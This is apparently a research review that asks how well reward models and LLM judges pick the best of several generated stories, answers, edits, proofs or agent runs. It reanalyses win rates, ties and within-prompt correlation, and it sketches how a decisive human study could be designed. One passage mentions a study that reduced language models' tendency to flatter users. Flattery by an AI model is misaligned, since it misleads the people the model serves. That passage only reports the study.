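The real interval lies between these two, and its width depends on how much opinion varied from prompt to prompt. It includes 50% if the underlying vote shares typically differ from their average by more than about 15 points. For example, they would differ by about that much if 71% of people favoured the model's choice on half of the prompts and 41% did on the other half. Such variation is quite plausible for short stories, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the model did better than chance.

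We can be much more confident that the result fell short of the predicted figure. Even a win rate of 72% would imply a ρ of only 0.17 and an accuracy of about 55%, as long as the workers could tell the stories apart.

### From human stories to machine stories

The reward model had learned which features separate popular Reddit stories from less popular ones, and those features may barely vary among stories by GPT-4.1. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or wordplay, while some losers were confusing or introduced too many characters. If nearly all of a generator's stories are clear and few have a good joke, most of what the model learned does little to help it choose between them.

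In the published paper's appendix, Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on five sets of writing comparisons by other researchers, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited versions of it. The model agreed with the labels 50%, 67%, 48%, 47% and 54% of the time, or 52% over all 4,736 pairs.

This matches the accuracy implied by the human study, though the match may be a coincidence because the tasks differ. Many of these comparisons are between drafts of the same passage, so small gaps in quality may have lowered the scores here too. But those gaps can't be the whole explanation, because on the set of 1,959 pairs where LitBench's model scored 54%, the best model by Li and colleagues reached 65%. They had trained it on a broad mix of preference data that included LitBench's pairs. The labels in that 1,959-pair set are therefore at least partly predictable, and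 LitBench's model missed much of what could be predicted.

Reward models can also react to whether a person or a machine wrote the text. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on sets of four stories, and some sets included one by a human author. The models tended to favour the machine-written stories. Several models chose the preferred story less than 25% of the time, which is worse than chance.

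Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs, many of which included machine-written stories. It reached 75% on the same test, which suggests that suitable training can make a model useful on machine-written stories. But their test is easier than choosing among one generator's stories, because the machine-written candidates came from four different language models. Language models also made most of the first judgements, which people then checked, so the 75% partly measures agreement with those models.

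The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained on stored pairs was also less accurate on its generator's outputs. Another reward model supplied the labels, so human taste or error could not have caused the drop.

### Votes as a measure of quality

Even on Reddit stories, the 78% accuracy measures agreement with votes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also reflect humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. Only some of these show in a story's text. A reward model can learn that Reddit voters like jokes, and it will then score new stories higher for containing them, whether or not other readers like jokes.

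To find out which qualities win votes, Fein and colleagues predicted the winner of each pair using only the differences between the two stories on 32 interpretable features, with 61% accuracy. Introspection, witty dialogue and stories that comment on themselves made a win more likely, while long passages of world-building made it less likely. These are properties of the writing, so the labels reflect more than popularity, though they still record the preferences of only one forum.

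The people who judged the new stories also differed from those who voted on the Reddit stories. The preprint describes Reddit's users as disproportionately male, educated and middle-class. They choose which stories to read and whether to vote, whereas the workers were paid to read assigned pairs. Some of the gap between 78% and 56% may therefore come from comparing two audiences, but there is no way to estimate how much without the workers' opinions on the Reddit stories.

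### "Consistently align"

The preprint's abstract says that the trained reward models "consistently align with human preferences in novel LLM-generated stories". "Consistently" is too strong, because more than four in ten votes went to the story the model ranked last out of 64. The plural "models" is also too broad, because the human study included only the scalar Llama model and not the generative model with the same offline accuracy.

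The published abstract says instead that the models' rankings "align more closely with human preferences", without saying what they are being compared with. In the discussion, Fein and colleagues still treat the human study as confirming that their models generalise to new machine-written stories. It would be more accurate to say that the stories the model ranked highest did slightly better than those it ranked lowest, on a sample of prompts too small to rule out chance.

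Other researchers already use LitBench's preference model on machine-written text. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) changed two language models to flatter users less, and used it to compare their stories with those of the original models. The altered Llama model won 88% of its comparisons and the altered Qwen model won 70%.

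These stories come from different models and may differ more than the candidates in one pool, so the 56% doesn't transfer directly. But the 88% is how often the new stories won on the reward model's score, not the share of readers who would prefer them. On Creative Writing v3, a benchmark in the same paper that a commercial language model grades, the altered Llama model improved much less, from 40.2 to 42.0. The two measures also disagreed about ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The fine-tuned model's Creative Writing v3 score fell by a quarter, but it still won 47% of the LitBench comparisons.

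## What have other human comparisons of selected outputs found?

LitBench's raters gave about 57% of their votes to the highest-scored story over the lowest-scored one. The result of any such study depends on the comparator, the output that people judge the selected one against. A user would rather know how much better the selected output is than the one they would have seen without selection. Two teams used ordinary outputs from the same generator as the comparator, and people clearly preferred the selected output in both studies.

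### Selected outputs against ordinary ones

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and write answers with references to questions mostly taken from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They also trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of such answers. For each question, their largest generator browsed and answered 64 times, and the reward model picked one answer. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time.

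A single answer is a random candidate, so this result measures the gain from selection alone. Under the normal model, a 68% win rate at n = 64 corresponds to an accuracy of about 59% on random pairs from the pool. With 64 candidates, a fairly weak verifier was therefore enough to produce this gain. Browsing may also have helped, because attempts that visit different websites probably differ more in quality than attempts that reword the same facts. Training the generator with reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, as people preferred the trained generator's answers to the original's 58% of the time.

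Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on comparisons that the selecting model had never seen, and used its scores to estimate how often people would prefer the best-of-n answers. The estimates matched the human preferences well. The training data may explain why this result is more encouraging than LitBench's. Most of the comparisons came from earlier versions of the same generator, with and without selection, so neither reward model had to judge an unfamiliar kind of text.

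The other team, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), worked on prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, they trained a small reward model on about 1,000 paragraphs that language models had drafted and professional writers had edited. It learned to prefer the edited version and to predict quality scores from 1 to 10. For the human study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction or marketing copy. Versions of both models fine-tuned for editing then produced 20 edits of each draft.

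Chakrabarty and colleagues discarded every edit that scored below its first draft. From the remaining edits, they took the highest-scored one and a random one. They recruited nine professional writers through leading creative writing programmes in the United States, and three of them ranked each set of two edits and the first draft. The highest-scored edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, where 1 is best.

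The writers agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time. In the abstract, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this figure as how often experts preferred the selected text, but in the introduction they describe it as how often experts agreed with the model's scores. The second description fits the analysis better because one of the three pairs in each set, the random edit against the first draft, doesn't include the selected text.

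The win rate over a random edit is the most useful number here, and it can be worked out from the published ones. Let a be the share of comparisons in which writers preferred the best edit to the random edit, b the share in which they preferred the best edit to the first draft, and c the share in which they preferred the random edit to the first draft. A text's rank is 1 plus the number of texts above it, so the best edit's average rank gives

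(1 − a) + (1 − b) = 0.58, and so a + b = 1.42

Because of the filter, the reward model always scored the best edit highest and the first draft lowest, so the 66% agreement is the average of a, b and c. Their sum is therefore 1.98, and c = 0.56. The random edit's average rank gives a + (1 − c) = 1.09, so a = 0.65 and b = 0.77. Using the first draft's average rank instead gives a = 0.72 and b = 0.70. The two answers differ because the three published average ranks add to 5.93 rather than 6, presumably because of ties.

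So the writers preferred the selected edit to a random one roughly 65% to 72% of the time. With 100 drafts, this result is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the three writers who ranked each set always agreed and so gave only one independent judgement per draft.

The filter makes it harder to say how accurate the reward model was. If it had removed nothing, these win rates would correspond to an accuracy of 59% to 64% on random pairs of edits. But it removed the lowest-scoring edits, so the random edit was harder to beat than a truly random one. If the filter removed half of the edits, the same win rates would correspond to an accuracy of 66% to 73%. The model scored 74% on the benchmark that Chakrabarty and colleagues compiled, although easy pairs of human and machine text raised that average. The human result is therefore compatible with offline accuracy predicting human judgement fairly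 well, unlike LitBench's result.

In both studies the reward model had trained on text much like the candidates it later scored, which may have helped it select well. In the second study, the best edit had the best average rank in every domain and for both generators, but its lead was larger for fiction than for the other domains and larger for GPT-4o than for Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data was mostly fiction and contained nothing written by Llama. Two studies on different tasks aren't enough to show that this similarity matters, and the tasks may have been easier than choosing among complete stories.

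### Does a wider score gap mean more agreement?

Offline accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but the three writers agreed with the scores more often when the gap was larger. When two texts in a set differed by half a point or less on the 10-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scored one only 55% of the time. That rose to 72.2% for all gaps above 1 point and 80% for gaps above 3 points. The writers' majority verdict matched the scores more closely than their individual verdicts did, as expected if some of the disagreement is noise in each person's ranking.

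Chakrabarty and colleagues took drafts that professionals had improved with about eight edits each, and applied the edits one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by about 0.2, so a gap of half a point is what two or three professional edits would add. Even with a gap that large, a writer's preference was still close to chance.

Agreement might rise with the score gap because writers prefer edited text, whatever its score, since the widest gaps must often come from pairs of the best edit and the first draft. But the win rates derived above suggest that the score itself matters. Against the same first draft, a random edit won about 56% of the time and the highest-scored edit won at least 70%.

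A developer can use the score gap to decide when to trust the selection. If the top two candidates are within half a point, the choice hardly matters, and the developer could use a simpler criterion such as length. If the best edit beats the first draft by 3 points, replacing the draft is fairly safe.

The meaning of a score gap depends on how the reward model was trained. Nakano and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, so any gap converts directly into a predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scored answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues' scores don't convert this way, so interpreting their gaps requires a measured curve like the one they report. Both methods can fail on unfamiliar outputs, as LitBench's near-even split at the widest gaps suggests.

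### Winning against another verifier's pick

Two other teams compared the picks of different verifiers. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge proposals for AI research. They wrote 60 topics and had a language model generate seven ideas for each (GLM-5.2 for 45 topics, DeepSeek-v4-pro for the other 15). Their reward model picked one idea per topic, as did a general-purpose reward model (InternLM2-20B-Reward) and two LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2). Two AI researchers independently compared IdeaReward's pick with each of the other three picks, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

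| Rival | IdeaReward's pick better | Worse | Tied | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 31 | 7 | 22 | 81.6% | 70% | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 63.3% | 57% | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | 10 | 28 | 68.8% | 60% | 0.050 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither verifier's picks were better. Only the win over InternLM2 is clearly significant. The result against GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, and the one against GLM-5.2 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with an unrounded p-value of 0.0501. Xin and colleagues also ran three tests, which calls for a stricter threshold than 0.05 for each.

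Win rates that exclude ties overstate the difference a user would notice. Between 22 and 30 of the 60 topics were ties, meaning that both verifiers picked the same idea or the experts found the two picks comparable. Some ties are unavoidable with only seven ideas to choose from, since two verifiers choosing at random would pick the same one on 8 or 9 of the 60 topics. IdeaReward picked a better idea than GPT-5.5 on 32% of topics and a worse one on 18%, and the remaining half were ties. If its true win rate without ties is 63.3%, confirming IdeaReward's advantage would take about 110 untied comparisons, or about 220 topics at the same rate of ties.

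The experts judged proposals rather than finished research, as Xin and colleagues also point out. An idea that reads well can still fail when someone tries it.

Xia and colleagues collected human rankings of stories before any verifier chose among them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each verifier then picked a story, and the verifier whose pick humans had ranked higher won. Xia and colleagues report that their StoryReward models picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases.

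That leaves at least 70% for wins and ties. A tie means that both verifiers picked the same story. If 10% were ties, StoryReward would have won at least 60% of all comparisons and at least two thirds of the untied ones.

The verifiers it beat may have been weak, though. Several existing reward models did worse than chance on Xia and colleagues' story benchmark. Their bias toward machine-written stories would matter less here, because one language model wrote all the candidates, but their poor results show that a verifier could beat others without being much good. Wins over other verifiers also wouldn't reveal a bias in how a verifier chooses. Xia and colleagues noticed, for example, that one of their own models chose stories with more irregular sentence lengths than the stories people had preferred in the benchmark. They suspect it had learned to treat irregularity, which is typical of human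 writing, as a sign of quality.

A ranking of the whole pool allows a better test. A random pick from 16 stories has an average rank of 8.5 and a perfect pick has rank 1, so the average rank of a verifier's picks would show where it falls between random and perfect selection. Researchers could also use the same rankings to score verifiers built after the annotation.

### Grading every candidate

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for mathematics. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and three experts graded all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The verifier was an LLM judge, also based on o3, which was given a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Its score was the median of five runs.

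The selected proofs had an average grade of 4.14. Always taking the proof with the highest human grade would have given 4.62. The selections of a simpler judge, which labelled each proof only correct or incorrect, averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it accepted.

Ma and colleagues report that their judge closed 78% of the gap between the simple judge and perfect selection. Recovery, as defined earlier, is measured from random choice instead, so the better judge's recovery was at least 78% if the simple judge did at least as well as random choice. The perfect selector's score of 4.62 is probably a little too high. It comes from choosing the proof with the highest grade in each pool and reporting that same grade, which favours proofs that an expert graded too generously.

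This result is much better than any of the studies of prose suggests, but the judge was helped by a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the steps that earn points. The experts had graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues removed the reference solution and marking scheme, selection became significantly worse. Nobody can write an equivalent scheme for picking the best story, and an unsolved problem has no reference solution.

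### How much does the comparator matter?

The table lists the human results together. Each row gives the comparator as well as the result, because the percentages aren't comparable without it.

| Study | Generator | n | Comparator | Raters | Result for the selected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3 with a web browser | 64 | One answer from the same generator | Contractors | Preferred 68% of the time |
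| Nakano and colleagues | Same | 64 | Answers by the people who demonstrated browsing | Contractors | Preferred 56% of the time |
| Nakano and colleagues | Same | 64 | Top-voted Reddit answer | New contractors with brief instructions | Preferred 69% of the time |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Editing models based on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | 20, before filtering | A random edit that passed the filter, and the first draft | Nine professional writers | Average rank 1.58, against 2.09 and 2.26 |
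| Xia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | Other verifiers' picks | Two annotators and a senior one | Worse in fewer than 30% of cases |
| Xin and colleagues | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-v4-pro | 7 | Three other verifiers' picks | Two AI researchers | Won 81.6%, 63.3% and 68.8% of untied cases |
| Ma and colleagues | o3 | 16 | A simpler judge's picks, and perfect selection | Three experts | Average grade 4.14, against 2.48 and 4.62 |

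WebGPT is the clearest example of how the choice of comparator affects the result. Judges preferred its selected answers to unselected answers from the same generator 68% of the time, to answers by the people who had demonstrated browsing 56% of the time, and to Reddit answers 69% of the time. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of selection. The demonstrators wrote their answers with the same browsing tool, and the generator had learned by imitating them, so the 56% reflects both selection and whatever the generator gained or lost through imitation. The Reddit comparison includes even more differences. Nakano and colleagues removed the references from the generator's answers to make the two look alike, but differences in style remained, and many Reddit answers had taken their authors little effort.

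Under the normal model, the same verifier can have different win rates depending on what its pick is compared with. If a verifier ranks 60% of random pairs correctly and selects from 16 candidates, and raters always recognise the better output, its pick would beat a random candidate 65% of the time and the lowest-scored candidate 79% of the time. It would beat the pick of a verifier with 55% accuracy and unrelated errors about 58% of the time, and the pick of an equally good verifier 50% of the time.

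Only a comparison with a random candidate measures what selection adds. Comparing the best candidate with the worst, as LitBench's study did, exaggerates that benefit, but it is still a sensible way to test whether the reward model has any skill when there are few raters.

Comparing the picks of two verifiers shows which verifier is better, but both may be poor. If the other verifier's accuracy is 40%, it tends to score the worse output higher, and a random choice from 16 candidates would beat its pick 65% of the time. A developer who has already decided to use selection needs this comparison to choose between two verifiers, but one deciding whether to pay for extra candidates needs a comparison with a random pick.

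When the candidates are edits, it is natural to compare the selected edit with the first draft, since the user already has that draft. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by including a random edit, although that edit had also benefited from some selection because of their filter.

In an example with four candidates from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, perfect selection gives a quality of 0.90 and random choice gives 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same top score is choosing at random, so it also gets 0.74. Its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieves, is zero, even though 0.74 might look respectable on its own.

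Some studies compare selected outputs with a good baseline but use no human raters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) measures how much best-of-8 selection improves on a random candidate, using two other reward models to score quality. *PaTaRM* (2025) also uses best-of-8 selection, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the selected answer is better than one from a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano. By that measure, one of the paper's reward models raised the win rate by about 5 points over a conventional reward model of the same size. Such tests are inexpensive, but they can't show whether people would agree. If the selecting and judging models both overrate long or confident answers, the selection will look better than it is.

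### What would a decisive study need?

None of these studies was designed to test whether offline accuracy predicts human judgement of selected outputs. A study designed for that would use new prompts and the generator the developer intends to use, and would sample as many candidates as the product would. Raters from the intended audience would compare the selected output with a random candidate from the same pool, in random order and without knowing which was which. When the random candidate is the selected one, which happens a quarter of the time with four candidates, the comparison should count as a tie, because leaving those cases out would overstate the benefit to users.

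The same raters should also judge some pairs from the offline benchmark, as suggested earlier for LitBench, to tell whether the reward model is less accurate on new outputs or the raters' tastes differ from those reflected in the benchmark. The raters should also judge some random pairs from the pool, to supply the accuracy that the normal model needs. The researchers could then predict the win rate and check the prediction.

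Suppose the aim is to detect a win rate of 55% over a random candidate, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold. The number of prompts needed is approximately

prompts = 7.85 × (variance of one prompt's vote share) / (0.55 − 0.50)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of success. With one vote per prompt, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, and the study needs about 780 prompts. With three votes per prompt, the variance has two parts. One is real variation between prompts. If true vote shares differ from their average by about 15 points, as in the earlier discussion of LitBench, this part is 0.15², or 0.0225. The other part is chance in who votes, which is (0.2475 − 0.0225)/3, or 0.075. The total is 0.0975, and the study needs about 306 prompts and 918 votes.

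Adding votes per prompt reduces uncertainty less efficiently than adding prompts. One vote on each of 780 prompts would reduce it as much as three votes on each of 306 prompts, which takes 918 votes. Repeated votes are still useful because only they show whether people disagree about the same pair. Under the same assumptions, 100 prompts with three votes each, as in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, would reliably detect only win rates of about 59% or more.

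This would not be expensive. Each vote would require reading two 550-word stories, or about a million words across all votes. At 240 words a minute, the reading would take 70 hours and cost about $840 at LitBench's minimum wage of $12 an hour. Professional writers would cost several times more.

One verifier would still give only one pair of accuracy and win rate to compare. Testing whether accuracy predicts win rate would require several verifiers with widely different offline accuracies, all choosing from the same pools. Each new verifier would add at most 918 votes, and fewer if its picks overlap with those of the others. With 16 candidates per prompt and more than about eight verifiers, having people grade every candidate, as Ma and colleagues did, would take less reading and would also show what a perfect selector could have achieved.

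## Why can a verifier agree with people overall yet choose badly within one prompt?

Some prompts are easier than others. A language model usually answers a question about a capital city well and a question about an obscure tax rule badly. A verifier that gives every answer about the capital a high score and every answer about the tax rule a low one will agree well with people's ratings across the two prompts, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so it needs a verifier that can tell those answers apart.

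### Splitting a score into two parts

Every score is the sum of the average score for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average:

score of a candidate = average score for the prompt + the candidate's deviation

Quality also splits into a prompt average and a deviation from it. All candidates in a pool share the prompt average, so only their deviations determine which one wins. The within-prompt correlation is calculated between deviations in score and deviations in quality. The overall correlation uses the full scores, including the prompt averages, for outputs from all prompts.

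In the earlier example, a judge gave the same score, say 0.8, to four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best candidate is about 0.16 above the average quality, but the judge's deviations are all zero, so its choice is random. Suppose a second prompt has four candidates, each 0.5 lower in quality than its counterpart in the first, and the judge gives them all 0.3. Across the eight outputs, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with quality, but its recovery is zero on both prompts.

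The overall correlation can also understate how well a verifier selects within a prompt. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ between prompts, which lowers the overall correlation without affecting any selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg shows that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

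Offline accuracy, as defined at the start, largely avoids this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The problem mostly affects developers who validate a verifier by correlating its scores with ratings, as many do for LLM judges that score each response out of 10 or 100.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and Landesberg compared each score with a reference label for that answer.

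The overall correlation between scores and labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The published figures show how little the overall correlation depended on ranking candidates. Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The overall correlation is the sum of two terms:

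overall = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers. A judge with the same prompt averages but random deviations would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, but zero recovery. With perfect deviations, its overall correlation would reach only 0.63.

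How much of the variance lies between prompts depends on the task. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, labelled as correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in those labels lay between prompts. The two correlations were much closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%.

### Whose judgements were the labels?

The labels in the main test are not human judgements. Landesberg describes them only as scores stored with the data. The prompts and sources of answers match those in Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), in which GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. Chatbot Arena, best known for its users' votes, supplied only the prompts.

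It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg says it was GPT-5, the same version that supplied the labels, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0. Landesberg and Narayan say it was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, and that GPT-5 did not offer a temperature of 0. The scores probably came from GPT-4.1-nano. Their correlation with GPT-5's labels was 0.47, which would be surprisingly low if GPT-5 had been the judge, since its successor GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on a sample of the same prompts. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the main result.

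So the main test most likely measures how well a weaker model reproduces a stronger model's preferences. The arithmetic of the split holds for any labels, but measuring the size of the gap for human judgements requires other data.

Machine translation provides some evidence, because researchers there have paid annotators to mark errors in many translations of the same text. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic metrics with these annotations for translations from English into German. MetricX-23, a trained metric that works much like a reward model, had a correlation of 0.68 with the annotations when all translations were pooled. The correlation fell to 0.45 among translations of the same source text, and to 0.30 for source texts whose translations all lacked major errors. A narrow spread of quality should produce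 this last drop. The correlation for BLEU, an old metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, rose from 0.19 when all translations were pooled to 0.30 among translations of the same text.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, give a more extreme case. One of the 26 metrics they compared had learned to predict quality from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot help choose between them. Yet its overall correlation with human ratings was 0.26, ranking it 13th, ahead of several metrics that read the translation.

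The gap therefore also appears with human labels. But the translations came from different systems, so they probably differ more from one another than several outputs from one generator would.

### Why were so many scores tied?

The judge in Landesberg's main test used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt were tied. Only 16.1% of pairs had equal labels, so most of the judge's ties were between candidates with different labels. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on translation metrics, proposes giving credit for a tie when people also rated the two outputs equally. That is reasonable for selection too, since choosing at random between equally good candidates doesn't make the selected output worse.

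Leaving out ties makes a verifier look much better than it is. On pairs where neither the scores nor the labels were tied, the judge ranked 67.6% correctly. Counting the judge's tied scores as coin flips, its accuracy was 55.2%. Under the normal model, an accuracy of 67.6% implies a recovery of 53%, while 55.2% implies 16%. The actual recovery was 21.0%, much closer to the lower prediction.

A finer scale might not help much. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, although real scores may bunch together more than simulated ones. In another test, on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per candidate reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy by only three percentage points. In many of the ties, the judge seems to have been unable to reliably tell the candidates apart.

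Rescaling the scores can't help either. Landesberg fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores into predicted labels while preserving their order. This raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

### Does direct comparison help?

A judge has to look for a difference when it is shown two answers together and asked which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs and compared the judge's choices with those implied by scoring each answer separately.

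| Method | Pairs tied | Accuracy with ties as half | Recovery, best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer separately | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two directly | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

These recoveries are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs include an answer from a model instructed to be unhelpful, and the judge almost always got those pairs right. The reported recoveries equal twice the accuracy minus one, so we can estimate recovery without these easy pairs. If both methods got nearly all of them right, recovery on the rest would be about 15% for separate scores and 58% for direct comparison. The easy pairs raise both reported recoveries by a few points but don't explain the difference between them.

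Landesberg says GPT-5 produced both the scores and the comparisons, but the scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano. If so, the test compared a weak judge scoring responses separately with a strong judge comparing them directly, and much of the gain could be due to the stronger judge.

The evidence for best-of-4 is mixed. Landesberg reused the available comparisons to rank the candidates for 3,741 prompts, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons needed to cover every pair of four candidates, and the same doubt about the judge applies here.

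In a stricter test, the same judge scored all four candidates separately and also compared all six pairs. Direct comparison did worse. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from separate scores and 12.3% from comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% from separate scores and 68.6% from comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

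These samples are too small to show that direct comparison is worse. The main test's margin of error for recovery was about 2 points with 5,000 prompts, which implies about 16 points with 100 prompts. Comparing two methods on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a drop of 14 points could still be due to chance. The strict test does show that the large gain in the best-of-2 test may not carry over to best-of-4.

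### How much within-prompt correlation is enough?

Landesberg estimates what a judge needs for a given recovery in best-of-4:

| Target recovery | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation needed | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy needed, ties as half | 54% | 60% | 69% | 76% |

On this basis, Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. But the thresholds for lower recovery seem too low. The judge in the main test met both requirements for 25% recovery, with an accuracy of 55.2% and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, but reached only 21.0%.

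The normal model's simpler rule is that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. This rule fits Landesberg's results quite well for five other judges, which scored the same sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
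| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was within about 6 points of recovery, whereas the overall correlation exceeded recovery by 11 to 23 points. The overall correlation still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery, so it can help a developer choose between judges tested on the same data, even though it exaggerates what any of them will achieve. GPT-5.2's large lead may be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5, which supplied the labels.

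The candidates in these tests came from several models or sets of instructions, but in a product they usually come from one generator. Landesberg therefore also ran a pilot in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The correlation was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts. The judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, and recovery was 2.2%.

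In the pilot, measured recovery was almost zero despite a high overall correlation. But with only 24 prompts, the margin of error is about 32 points if recovery varies as much between prompts as in the main test. The result is therefore compatible with both zero recovery and the 29% expected from the within-prompt correlation.

### Picking one sound run from several flawed ones

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on the work of research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report, in *Time to REFLECT*. They took runs by capable agents and had a language model insert one flaw into a copy of each, such as an invented finding, a search that ignored part of the question or a citation to the wrong source. Two annotators checked that each edit introduced the intended flaw and no other major one. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score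 than the flawed copy.

The highest accuracy by any judge was 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in the use of tools and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. A tie counted as a failure, and the judges gave whole-number ratings on short scales, so accuracy near 50% does not necessarily mean that a judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning flaws. Random scores without ties would have got about half right, so Qwen3-32B probably tied most pairs rather than preferring nearly every flawed copy.

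The two versions of a run differ in only one passage, so they share nearly everything that determines the score. Judges did better when they scored only the affected step, with the earlier steps as context. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%.

Wang, He and colleagues then grouped each original with four to seven flawed copies, and the judge had to score the original above all of them. Accuracy fell, most of all when judges assessed the whole process instead of the final report. Some drop is unavoidable, as with RewardBench 2's four-way test. If a judge ranked the original above each flawed copy 80% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would rank the original above all four copies 41% of the time and above all seven 21% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that judges become worse at telling runs apart when there are more of them, but accuracy on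 single pairs does overstate how often a judge will find the one sound run.

The labels record whether a flaw is present, which is more objective than a preference but may matter less to a reader. One example changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations. A judge that misses the error fails the test, though many users wouldn't notice it either.

### Is overall agreement enough for ranking whole models?

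Defenders of overall measures can reply that many evaluations compare whole models rather than select among candidate answers, and that errors on individual prompts matter less when averaged over thousands of them. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and a judge identifies the better answer 70% of the time. The judge will then prefer A's answer on 54% of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, it will rank A higher about 99% of the time, despite being wrong on about 300 of them.

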